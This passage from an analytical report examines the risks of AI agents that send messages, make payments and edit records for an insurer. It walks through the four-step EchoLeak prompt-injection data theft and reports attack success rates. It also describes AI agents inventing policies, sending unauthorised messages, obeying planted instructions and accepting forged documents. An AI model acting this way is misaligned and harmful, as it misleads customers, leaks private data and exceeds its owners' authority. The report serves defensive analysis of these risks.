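Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply them, so the tribunal did not test whether a contract term could have protected the airline. An insurer with a clear disclaimer might do better, but it would have to tell customers not to rely on its letters.

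Customers can also punish a false statement without going to court. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes an April 2025 incident at Cursor, an AI coding tool. Users found that switching devices logged them out, and wrote to customer support. An AI bot called "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. The email called the limit of one device per subscription a "core security feature", eWeek reported. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised and said that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

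Air Canada's chatbot misstated a real policy, so comparing its answer with the published page would have exposed the error. Cursor's bot invented a policy to explain a fault, and there was no published policy to compare it with. A check on outgoing messages therefore has to confirm that a published rule supports each statement, because a check for contradictions alone would miss an invented policy. An agent may also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. After a storm, an insurer's agent could misread a flood exclusion and repeat the error to hundreds of policyholders before any of them complains.

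### The lethal trifecta

An accurate message can still do harm if it contains something the recipient should not see. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an outsider cause such a leak on purpose: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent collect the data and send it out. Meta's Rule of Two extends the idea to agents that change things.

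A single email tool can give an agent all three abilities, as in Meta's example of a mail assistant. Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data out, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link to click. An agent that cannot send email may therefore still have another way to send data out.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, even though it could not send email on its own. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case. Copilot could read every email and file that its user could open. It searched the user's inbox for relevant material, so anyone could supply it with text by emailing the user. The program that displayed its answers also loaded images automatically. Loading an image sends a request to a web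 address, and that address can contain data.

The attack combined these permissions in four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote an answer that included an image address with confidential details in it.
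4. The employee's screen tried to load the image, which delivered the details to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click anything, and the only visible sign was what looked like a broken image. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a list of approved sites for images. The attack got past all three. None of them limited which internal files Copilot could use while it was processing a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents and basing access on where content came from.

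Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and found no evidence of exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that caused concrete data theft in a production system. That seems too strong, because EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and Willison lists similar exploits against widely used products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. McKerchar also describes the best-known attacks as mostly research demonstrations. He cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, but these were attempts, not successful thefts. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because an EchoLeak victim would have had little reason to report a broken image.

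A later Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, had a gap in its approval rules. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a May 2026 report that the agent could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could leak data, including links that let an attacker download the user's files. An organisation deciding which messages count as internal has to consider whether a message loads outside content, as well as who receives it.

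### How often prompt injection succeeds

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public contests in which people write prompt injections. It builds a benchmark from attacks that work on several models, with scenarios such as stealing private data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, both published in September, report results on closely matching sets of about 1,800 attacks. Anthropic also had Fable 5.1 tested in other ways, with very different results.

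| Test | Attempts per scenario | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, fixed attacks | 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% (chance of at least one success) |
| Same | 15 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% (same measure) |
| Same | 15 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% (same measure) |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 200 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Same, with injection detectors on | 200 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
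| Controlling a computer screen, trained attacker | 200 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser, fixed attacks, with full safeguards | 10 | Claude Fable 5.1 | None in 110 scenarios |

Newer models resist the fixed attacks much better than older ones. In Anthropic's comparison, most models from other developers had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The figures for Astra and Fable 5.1 are not strictly comparable, because the two companies ran the benchmark with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is also no longer Anthropic's latest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer ones on November 9.

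The coding result is much worse than the benchmark result because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this setup highly permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and are more likely to be caught if they keep trying. The 56.87% is therefore probably too high for an ordinary attacker, but the 1.0% may be too low for one who studies a particular company's agent.

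The coding result also depended on which model answered. Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity content redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Insurance letters should rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter, but the insurer should still find out which models its supplier can substitute and test those too.

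A stranger can attack a public mailbox repeatedly, which makes a breach more likely. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1's result of 2 scenarios in 14 looks far better, but the two tests may have differed.

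An attacker can also email many agents once each rather than trying one agent repeatedly. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. On the fixed benchmark, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If that rate held in practice, an attacker who reached 1,000 agents could expect about one success.

Some recent results suggest that good safeguards can stop nearly all known attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode that screens both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. None of the 720 attacks succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such screen would stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in the task.

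Claims work has the same difficulty, because insurers expect outsiders to send requests. An email asking the insurer to send a copy of the file to the claimant's new lawyer may come from the claimant or from someone trying to steal the file. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a detector of suspicious text would not help. The insurer has to verify who sent the request before the agent acts on it.

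### Why approving a message does not undo the read

By the time a person reviews the agent's draft of an outgoing message, the agent has already read the claim file, and the medical details in it may have left the insurer's systems. Rejecting the draft does not undo that disclosure. OpenAI notes that prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may go to the model provider even if a company runs the harness on its own machines.

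The agent might also include the details in a web search or in the address of an image, neither of which the handler checks. If it remembers earlier cases, it might mention those details in a letter to a different claimant, and a handler who doesn't know the first case may not notice. In EchoLeak, displaying the answer was enough to leak the data, so there was no outgoing message to approve.

The insurer therefore needs to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends. If the agent can search every file, a successful prompt injection in one claimant's letter puts every policyholder's medical history at risk. Restricting the agent to the file for that claim would limit the attacker to that file, much of which the claimant already knows, even with the same gate on outgoing mail.

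### Damaging and unrequested messages

An agent can embarrass its owner without revealing a secret or misstating a policy. Willison quotes *The Economist* on DPD, a delivery company that turned off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers realised it would swear if told to. The incident was more annoying than costly. An agent that contacts people on its own initiative could do more damage, because the recipients have not provoked it and may take the message seriously.

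OpenAI tested how often its models do such things in simulated workplaces with messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when to pause and ask the user, for example before sending certain messages.

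| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Sending data where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Changing the model affected unauthorised messages more than adding the policy did. The policy helped the older model considerably, but Astra leaked data at about the same rate with or without it. Telling a model to ask before sending is weak protection for private data if the model does not recognise that it is about to disclose any.

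OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not predict how often an agent would write to the wrong person in ordinary use. The tasks also rely on confusion about instructions and permissions. A claims agent needs a separate test for handling people who call or write to ask, sometimes persuasively, for information about someone else's claim.

In another simulation, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and left a message board where they would find it, without asking them to use it. The board contained instructions to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to draw out this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. But the result suggests that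 an agent with permission to post may join a conversation unrelated to its task, and even make promises there.

### Known contacts, templates and free text

The insurer can restrict whom the agent writes to, what it can write, or both, instead of approving every message or none.

| What the agent may send | Wrong statements | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template to a contact on record | Only if it picks the wrong template, case or details | Limited to the details the template includes |
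| Free text to a contact on record | Possible in any sentence | Another person's data can reach the contact |
| Free text to anyone | Possible in any sentence | Anything the agent can read can reach an attacker |

Restricting recipients mainly protects against theft. It would not have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot gave the wrong answer to a genuine customer. Templates protect better against wrong statements, because a person has approved the wording in advance. They can still do harm if the agent sends the wrong one, such as a rejection letter to someone whose claim the insurer has accepted.

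A rule that the agent may only reply to people who write to it does not restrict recipients much, because an attacker can become a permitted recipient by writing first. The insurer should therefore take addresses from its own records, not from the incoming email. A template is also no longer fixed if the agent can fill in free text or choose a web address, and either can carry private data.

Suppose 200 of the claims agent's 400 daily actions are messages, and 150 of those are document requests that fit a template. If each check takes three minutes, a handler would need ten hours a day to check all 200 messages, but only two and a half hours to check the 50 free-text ones. The insurer could let the document requests go out without approval and still require it for letters that explain coverage, discuss liability or answer an unusual question.

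Permission to send messages can carry very different levels of risk. An agent that writes free text to any address without approval belongs in Tier 3, because a single message can disclose anything the agent can read. A lower tier is defensible for an agent that only sends fixed templates to contacts on record, as long as it has no other risky powers. In particular, it must not be able to edit contact details, because it could then send messages to anyone.

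## Executing payments and other transactions

The insurer's second handover would let the claims agent pay claims itself. Unlike a wrong letter, a wrong payment has an exact cost. The insurer's chances of getting the money back depend on how the agent paid. If recovery fails, who bears the loss depends largely on what the agent was authorized to do.

### From request to settlement

Suppose the claims agent wants to pay a repair firm $900. The payment goes through four stages:

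1. The agent requests it by calling a payment tool with the amount, the recipient and the claim number.
2. The insurer's payment system authorises it after checking the agent's credentials and limits, and the bank makes its own checks.
3. The bank executes the order by sending the payment.
4. The two banks settle, meaning that money moves between them, and the repair firm can spend the $900.

A payment order is simple to cancel until the bank executes it. After that, the options differ widely by payment method. In the United States they are roughly as follows.

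| Payment method | Time to arrive | What the payer can do after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The issuer reserves the money at once; the merchant receives it within days | Dispute the charge, often for up to 120 days |
| Batch bank transfer (ACH) | Same day to a few days | Reverse specific errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount, within five banking days, if the money is still there |
| Wire transfer | Usually the same day | Ask the recipient's bank to return it |
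| Instant payment (FedNow, RTP) | Seconds, at any hour | Ask for it back; the recipient can refuse |
| Cryptocurrency | Seconds to about an hour | Ask the recipient; some issuers can freeze their coins |

A successful card dispute, called a chargeback, moves the loss to someone else, usually the merchant. Cryptocurrency has no equivalent. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, describes x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets an agent receive a payment request and pay it in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). The payment settles instantly, and nobody has a right to reverse it. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse a transaction, but most do so only when a court or the police ask.

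An agent that can choose its own payment method can therefore turn a recoverable error into a permanent one, so the insurer should choose the method itself. Slow methods also leave time for a check. If the bank sends batch transfers at five o'clock, a handler who spots a wrong payment at three can still delete it, whereas an instant payment would already have arrived.

### Permission to pay and authority to commit

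A payment can pass every technical check without anyone having authorised it. For example, OpenAI's invoice agent renews a document-signing subscription that it has permission to pay for, but it has no authority to sign the company up for another term.

Suppose an agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and renews a $400-a-month subscription for three years. The renewal commits the company to $14,400, but the limit doesn't prevent it because it applies to each payment as it leaves the account, and each monthly payment is only $400.

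OpenAI recommends tying the agent's authority to its task and requiring an independent approval for any new commitment. The payment system could enforce this by accepting only payments that match an approved invoice and a purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the system would reject it and the agent would have to ask for approval. The agent would also have to ask about a genuine invoice with a missing order number, even though sorting out such gaps is one reason to use an agent instead of fixed rules.

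Many transactions bind a company without an immediate payment. *Agentic Commerce* (Faquir and Werle, 2025), an article for the accounting firm Crowe, gives examples such as negotiating freight rates and cancelling subscriptions. An agent that cancelled the insurer's own liability cover would spend nothing and might save money that month. The claims agent's payments can also have legal effects beyond the amount paid. Paying part of a disputed claim may weaken the insurer's later argument that the policy does not cover the damage.

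An organisation should therefore list the commitments an agent can make and, separately, the money it can spend. ARC, the scheme under which a payment agent scored 1 for action authority, has no separate dimension for commitments.

### Authorising a purchase when nobody is present

Online shops have usually assumed that a person clicks "buy". If an agent buys something while its user is asleep, the merchant needs other proof that the user agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies that proof with mandates, which are signed, limited authorisations that the agent must present to make a purchase.

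The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each can be open, with limits that a future purchase must meet, or closed, for one particular purchase. Some descriptions, including FBT Gibbons's, still use the names "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate" from an earlier version.

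Take an office manager who wants an agent to buy 20 chairs for at most $3,000 when a suitable offer appears. The purchase would work like this:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate with these limits.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows the limits to the manager, who signs both mandates. The mandates include the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature later.
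3. The agent finds chairs for $2,800. The merchant sends it a signed checkout listing the items and price.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that checkout with its own key.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the Payment Mandates with each other and releases a payment credential for the purchase.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. Both return signed receipts.

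| Document | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, or an agent provider that the checker trusts | Limits on what the agent may buy | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user, or an agent provider that the checker trusts | Limits on how the agent may pay | Credential provider and, where relevant, card network |
| Checkout | Merchant | Items and price | Merchant, against the closed mandate |
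| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | A fingerprint of the checkout | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | Payment details and the same fingerprint | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, and it changes if anyone alters the items or the price. A merchant can check that the signatures are valid, that the fingerprint matches the checkout it issued, and that the purchase meets every limit it receives. If the chairs cost $3,100, or the agent swaps them for desks, the check fails. AP2 treats any agent in the chain as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code to do these checks, even if the merchant uses an agent for everything else.

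A merchant can check a purchase only against conditions that someone has written down. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes an agent that books a flight meeting all of a traveller's criteria but leaving one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. That booking would pass every check against the traveller's mandate. The invoice agent's renewal would also pass if its mandate allowed "software from approved vendors under $5,000", but not if the mandate required a purchase order number. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits like this one, but the company still has to think of them in advance.

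Mandates give similar, partial protection against prompt injection. Hidden text on a web page cannot raise the manager's $3,000 limit once the manager has signed it, but it can steer the agent to a shop that sells poor chairs for $2,999. The agent also drafts the limits. If an attacker has already influenced the agent, the draft may be too broad, and the protection then depends on whether the manager reads the screen before signing.

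AP2 has two further gaps that matter for companies. It allows a trusted agent provider to vouch for the open mandates in place of the user's signature, which makes the evidence of consent only as reliable as the provider's records. The specification also forbids an agent to use one open mandate for several purchases, but it relies on the agent to comply. A merchant that sees only its own sale cannot tell whether the agent has just bought 20 chairs elsewhere. The credential provider is better placed to notice because it releases the payment credentials.

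AP2 would help the invoice agent more than the claims agent, because an insurer paying a claim receives no merchant checkout to sign. AP2 is also unfinished: the current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another or the procedure for resolving disputes. Its developers are continuing to standardise it in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards.

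### The card networks' schemes in late 2026

Card fraud checks look for signs of a human customer, so they can block purchases made by agents. According to FBT Gibbons, a card issuer may see a purchase coming from a data centre, with no typing or screen movement, and text a one-time code. The agent cannot receive the text, so the purchase fails. Card networks' rules also divide payments into those the cardholder starts and those a merchant starts under an earlier agreement. An agent's purchase from a shop that its user has never visited fits neither type.

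The three largest US networks have each built a scheme for agents.

| Network | How agents pay | Rules and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Intelligent Commerce issues tokens that replace card numbers; the Trusted Agent Protocol identifies approved agents to merchants | Express rules for agent payments since April 2026; the cardholder answers for the agent's actions |
| Mastercard | Agent Pay issues tokens for agents; Verifiable Intent records what the user asked for | Product programmes; the public transaction rules did not mention agents as of spring 2026 |
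| American Express | ACE, a developer kit for registered agents | Agent Purchase Protection covers cardholders for purchases by registered agents |

Visa's scheme has the most detailed public rules. According to Goodwin, a company that offers agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the agent company TinyFish, reports that Visa makes the cardholder responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". On July 2, Visa (2026) announced live purchases by agents at independent European merchants. TinyFish counted more than 30 card issuers but only four merchants.

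Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, as Mastercard's chief digital officer explained in March (Fourez (2026), *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The payments news site PYMNTS reported that Mastercard added trust and intelligence services to Agent Pay in September (*Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments*, 2026) and that Visa released a new version of its agent wallet in November (*Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). Mastercard and Visa are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

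These schemes are better at identifying an agent than at resolving a complaint about what it bought. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay considers ordinary fraud reasonably well covered, since the issuer usually bears the loss if the agent authenticated properly. But no network has settled who pays when a genuine agent misunderstands a genuine instruction. TinyFish found no dispute category for agent purchases in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no field for the content of a mandate, so a company with complete AP2 records could still have no standard place to submit them.

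American Express is the partial exception. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, named it as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. This promise covers the cardholder, but Suresh, who speaks for a company that serves merchants, points out that it does not settle what the merchant loses.

### Who bears the loss

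PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that an agent cannot be legally responsible under existing US law. The agent cannot pay damages either, so the loss falls on a person or a company.

A dispute over the invoice agent's renewal would start with whether a contract exists. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The company therefore cannot escape the renewal merely because nobody there saw it. The company could still argue that the agent exceeded its authority, but the vendor would reply that the company had equipped the agent to pay bills and that the vendor had no way of knowing the limits of the agent's task.

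Separate rules cover the payment. Goodwin consider disputes between a customer and a bank largely settled, mostly in the bank's favour.

| Payment | Law | Who usually bears the loss if the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The consumer, who gave the agent the credentials |
| With a consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The consumer; but the merchant if the consumer did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed |
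| Commercial payment order or wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

The last row matters most to the insurer. If a prompt injection makes the claims agent order a transfer to a criminal, and the order arrives with the right credentials through the agreed channel, the bank can generally hold the insurer to the order even though nobody there authorised it. The insurer would have to recover the money from the criminal, the company that supplied the agent or its own insurance.

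FBT Gibbons are less sure than Goodwin that the consumer rules are settled. Regulation E's test is only whether someone had authority to make a transfer, and no regulator has addressed a case where an agent had authority to buy a filter but bought the wrong one at twice the price. FBT Gibbons also expect that such a purchase may count as authorised, so the two firms differ mainly in how certain they are.

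Neither the payment rules nor the card networks settle disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide these case by case, based on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would give providers a strong reason to make agents ask more questions. It is still only a proposal, so a company buying an agent has to negotiate liability for these losses in its contract.

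A group of global banks warned in September that shopping agents risk outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details (Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Banks have an interest in avoiding liability, but consumers would share the problem, because a bank may be able to see what an agent spent and not what its user asked for.

### US bank guidance and the exclusion of agents

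American banks have long followed official guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on faulty quantitative models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 version with a letter, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026)). The new guidance excludes agentic AI, but the exclusion is narrower than it may sound.

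A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should still determine the controls for any tool it does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these systems remain subject to the general expectations for banks, and notes that the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of agentic AI.

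Including agents in the guidance would have had limited effect, because it sets no enforceable standards for any model and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. The guidance does cover a conventional statistical model that screens an agent's payments for fraud, so a large bank might apply it to the fraud model but not to the agent.

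The main loss is a shared method for independently validating models before first use, monitoring them afterwards and keeping an inventory of them. The guidance describes all three practices, and each would suit a payment agent. A bank can apply them voluntarily, and so could the claims agent's insurer, which is not a bank.

### Experiments with agents that trade

Laws and protocols deal with a purchase after an agent has chosen it, but a few experiments have tested how well agents choose. The best known is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, let a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

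In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. The shop lost money without making any large payment, through transactions that the agent had full permission to make.

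The second phase, reported in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools for tracking stock and customers. A second agent acted as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive agent helped less, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

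The agents still had trouble with commitments. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. As with the invoice agent, the problem was the contract, which a spending limit would not have caught in time.

Hostile customers did far more damage. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the shop in its newsroom, and journalists talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a games console. After Andon Labs added a chief executive agent, a journalist forged board documents suspending its powers, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. A claims agent will probably face more customers like these than the agent in Anthropic's office did, because claimants gain money if they persuade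 it.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from late 2025, tested agents in a simulated market. In a typical run, 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or home repairs among 300 business agents, which described their services and made offers. Customer agents tended to accept the first acceptable offer, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Longer lists of businesses did not lead to better choices, because most models contacted only a few of them. Microsoft also let some businesses cheat, with methods ranging from fake awards to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these methods, but prompt injection led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the cheating businesses.

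In Anthropic's Project Deal, reported in 2026, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel runs with models of different strength, employees with a stronger model got better terms, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. A company whose agent negotiates with suppliers could lose money this way for months without noticing, since every transaction would look normal.

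All of these models are now out of date, and current ones would probably do better. The sums were small, and most experiments had no human shopkeeper or buyer for comparison. The results are therefore of little use for estimating the claims agent's error rate. They are better evidence of the kinds of error to expect. The errors included bad bargains, false documents and unlawful promises, all within the agents' technical permissions.

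### The most that a payment agent can lose

If the only safeguard were a limit of $5,000 per payment, an attacker who controlled the claims agent could take $2 million a day until someone stopped the attack. Adding a $50,000 limit on total daily payments would reduce the loss far more than halving the per-payment limit. The following figures assume that the insurer recovers nothing.

| Limits | Stopped after one day | Stopped after two days | Stopped after 14 days |
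|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | $2 million | $4 million | $28 million |
| $2,500 per payment | $1 million | $2 million | $14 million |
| $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day | $50,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

If the insurer's daily total resets at midnight, an attacker can send $50,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $50,000 ten minutes later, so the insurer could lose $100,000 before anyone has time to react. Limiting the total over any 24-hour period avoids this.

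The daily limit also has to leave room for ordinary business. If the agent makes 40 genuine payments a day averaging $900, it sends $36,000, and a limit of $50,000 leaves $14,000. After a storm, 100 claims in a day at the same average would total $90,000, and the insurer would have to raise the limit or make policyholders wait. The insurer should decide beforehand who may raise the limit, because an attacker could invent an emergency to get it raised.

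A patient attacker could steal the spare $14,000 a day without blocking any genuine payment. If the insurer finds the theft only at an audit after two weeks, it loses $196,000, almost twice as much as in a two-day attack that uses the full limit. Bank monitoring may not help much. Faquir and Werle warn that familiar warning signs, such as a sudden change in account activity, may not appear when an agent's transactions stay within normal-looking limits. Matching each day's payments to approved claims would be more likely to expose the theft, and would do so sooner.

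A daily limit does not reduce losses from small, ordinary errors. If payment mistakes cost the insurer $300 a day, a $50,000 limit will not change that. The insurer therefore needs the limit to cap losses from attacks and a separate way to reduce errors, and it should not treat a low error rate as a reason to raise the limit.

For small purchases, a fixed balance is simpler than a daily limit. Kiplinger passes on advice to give a shopping agent its own account with little money in it. An agent that can spend only a prepaid $500 can lose at most $500 of the company's cash, however long the company takes to notice, as long as the account cannot refill automatically or go into overdraft. Such an agent could reasonably be classified below Tier 3 if it also cannot accept contracts. Otherwise, it could use $400 of the balance to renew a subscription for three years.

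## Changing authoritative and regulated records

The insurer's third handover would let the claims agent update claim files by itself. If the agent changes a field from "not at fault" to "at fault", other people and software will treat the change as correct and act on it without checking who made it. This can look like the mildest of the three powers because the change itself doesn't move money or send a letter.

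### Why a wrong entry differs from a wrong answer

An authoritative record is the copy of a fact that an organisation, its auditors or its regulator treats as the true one. The database that holds it is the system of record. An insurer may have a policyholder's address in its claims database, its billing system and a dozen emails. If the addresses differ, staff use the one in the claims database, whether or not it is correct.

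When an agent gives a wrong answer, usually only one person reads it, and that person can question it. For example, a claims handler who is told that a policyholder caused a collision may open the police report and disagree. If the agent writes the error in the claim file instead, the billing software will use it without checking, and a handler who reads it months later will probably assume that a colleague looked into it.

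Missing entries spread the same way. *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, a guide for financial firms that keep a register of their AI agents, warns that an agent missing from the register will also be missing from every dashboard and report built from it, and no error will appear. The playbook therefore tests whether the register is complete before testing whether its entries are accurate. It also describes "reconciliation theater", a comparison that shows a 100% match because it covers only items already in the register. The insurer would make this mistake if it checked its claim files against the billing system, which copies from them. It should compare the claim files with the police reports, letters and invoices that came from outside.

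### One false entry over four months

Suppose a delivery van hits a policyholder's parked car. The police report refers to "driver 1" and "driver 2", and the agent mixes them up.

1. On 2 March, the agent records the policyholder as at fault. The insurer pays $6,000 for repairs, which it would owe either way, but nobody asks the van's insurer to pay it back.
2. On 31 March, the finance department closes the quarter. It expects no repayment, so it reports the cost of claims $6,000 too high. The insurer also sends the fault record to a database that other insurers use.
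3. On 1 April, the billing system renews the policy. It reads the fault field and raises the yearly premium from $1,200 to $1,500, which the policyholder pays.
4. In June, the policyholder applies to insure a second car. An underwriter sees the at-fault claim and refuses.
5. On 30 June, the policyholder complains, and a handler finds the error.

Restoring the backup from 1 March would remove the false entry, along with everything else the insurer has recorded in the 120 days since. If 160 of the agent's 400 daily actions are record updates, the insurer would lose 19,200 updates, nearly all correct. Restoring only the fault field would avoid this loss, but it would not refund the policyholder's overpayment, correct the quarter's accounts, remove the fault from the shared database or reverse the underwriter's refusal.

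The insurer has to repair each effect separately. It must refund $300, correct the accounts, notify the shared database, reopen the application and ask the van's insurer for the $6,000, if the deadline has not passed. It can do this only if it knows who used the entry. It could find out from a log of every system and person that read the field between 2 March and 30 June, but not from a backup, which holds only the old value.

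The harm also depends on how long errors last. At the agent's overall error rate of one in 200, 160 updates a day produce 0.8 false entries. If each lasts 120 days, the claim files contain about 96 false entries at any time. If a weekly comparison with the source documents catches them after three or four days on average, the files contain about three. The agent makes as many mistakes in both cases, but with the weekly comparison far fewer people and systems have time to act on them.

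### Append, correct, overwrite and delete

Write access covers four operations, and they differ in how much of the old record survives.

| Operation | Example | What remains of the old entry | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Add a note that the police report has arrived | All of it | Add a second note withdrawing the first |
| Correct with history kept | Change the fault field, while the system keeps the old value, the time and the author | The old value, marked as out of date | Make the old value current again |
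| Overwrite | Replace the value in the fault field | Nothing outside backups | Find the value in a backup or a source document |
| Delete | Remove the claim file | Nothing outside backups | Restore the file, if someone notices that it has gone |

Overwriting a record can be worse than deleting it. A claims handler who finds a file missing knows that something is wrong, but a file with a wrong value looks normal.

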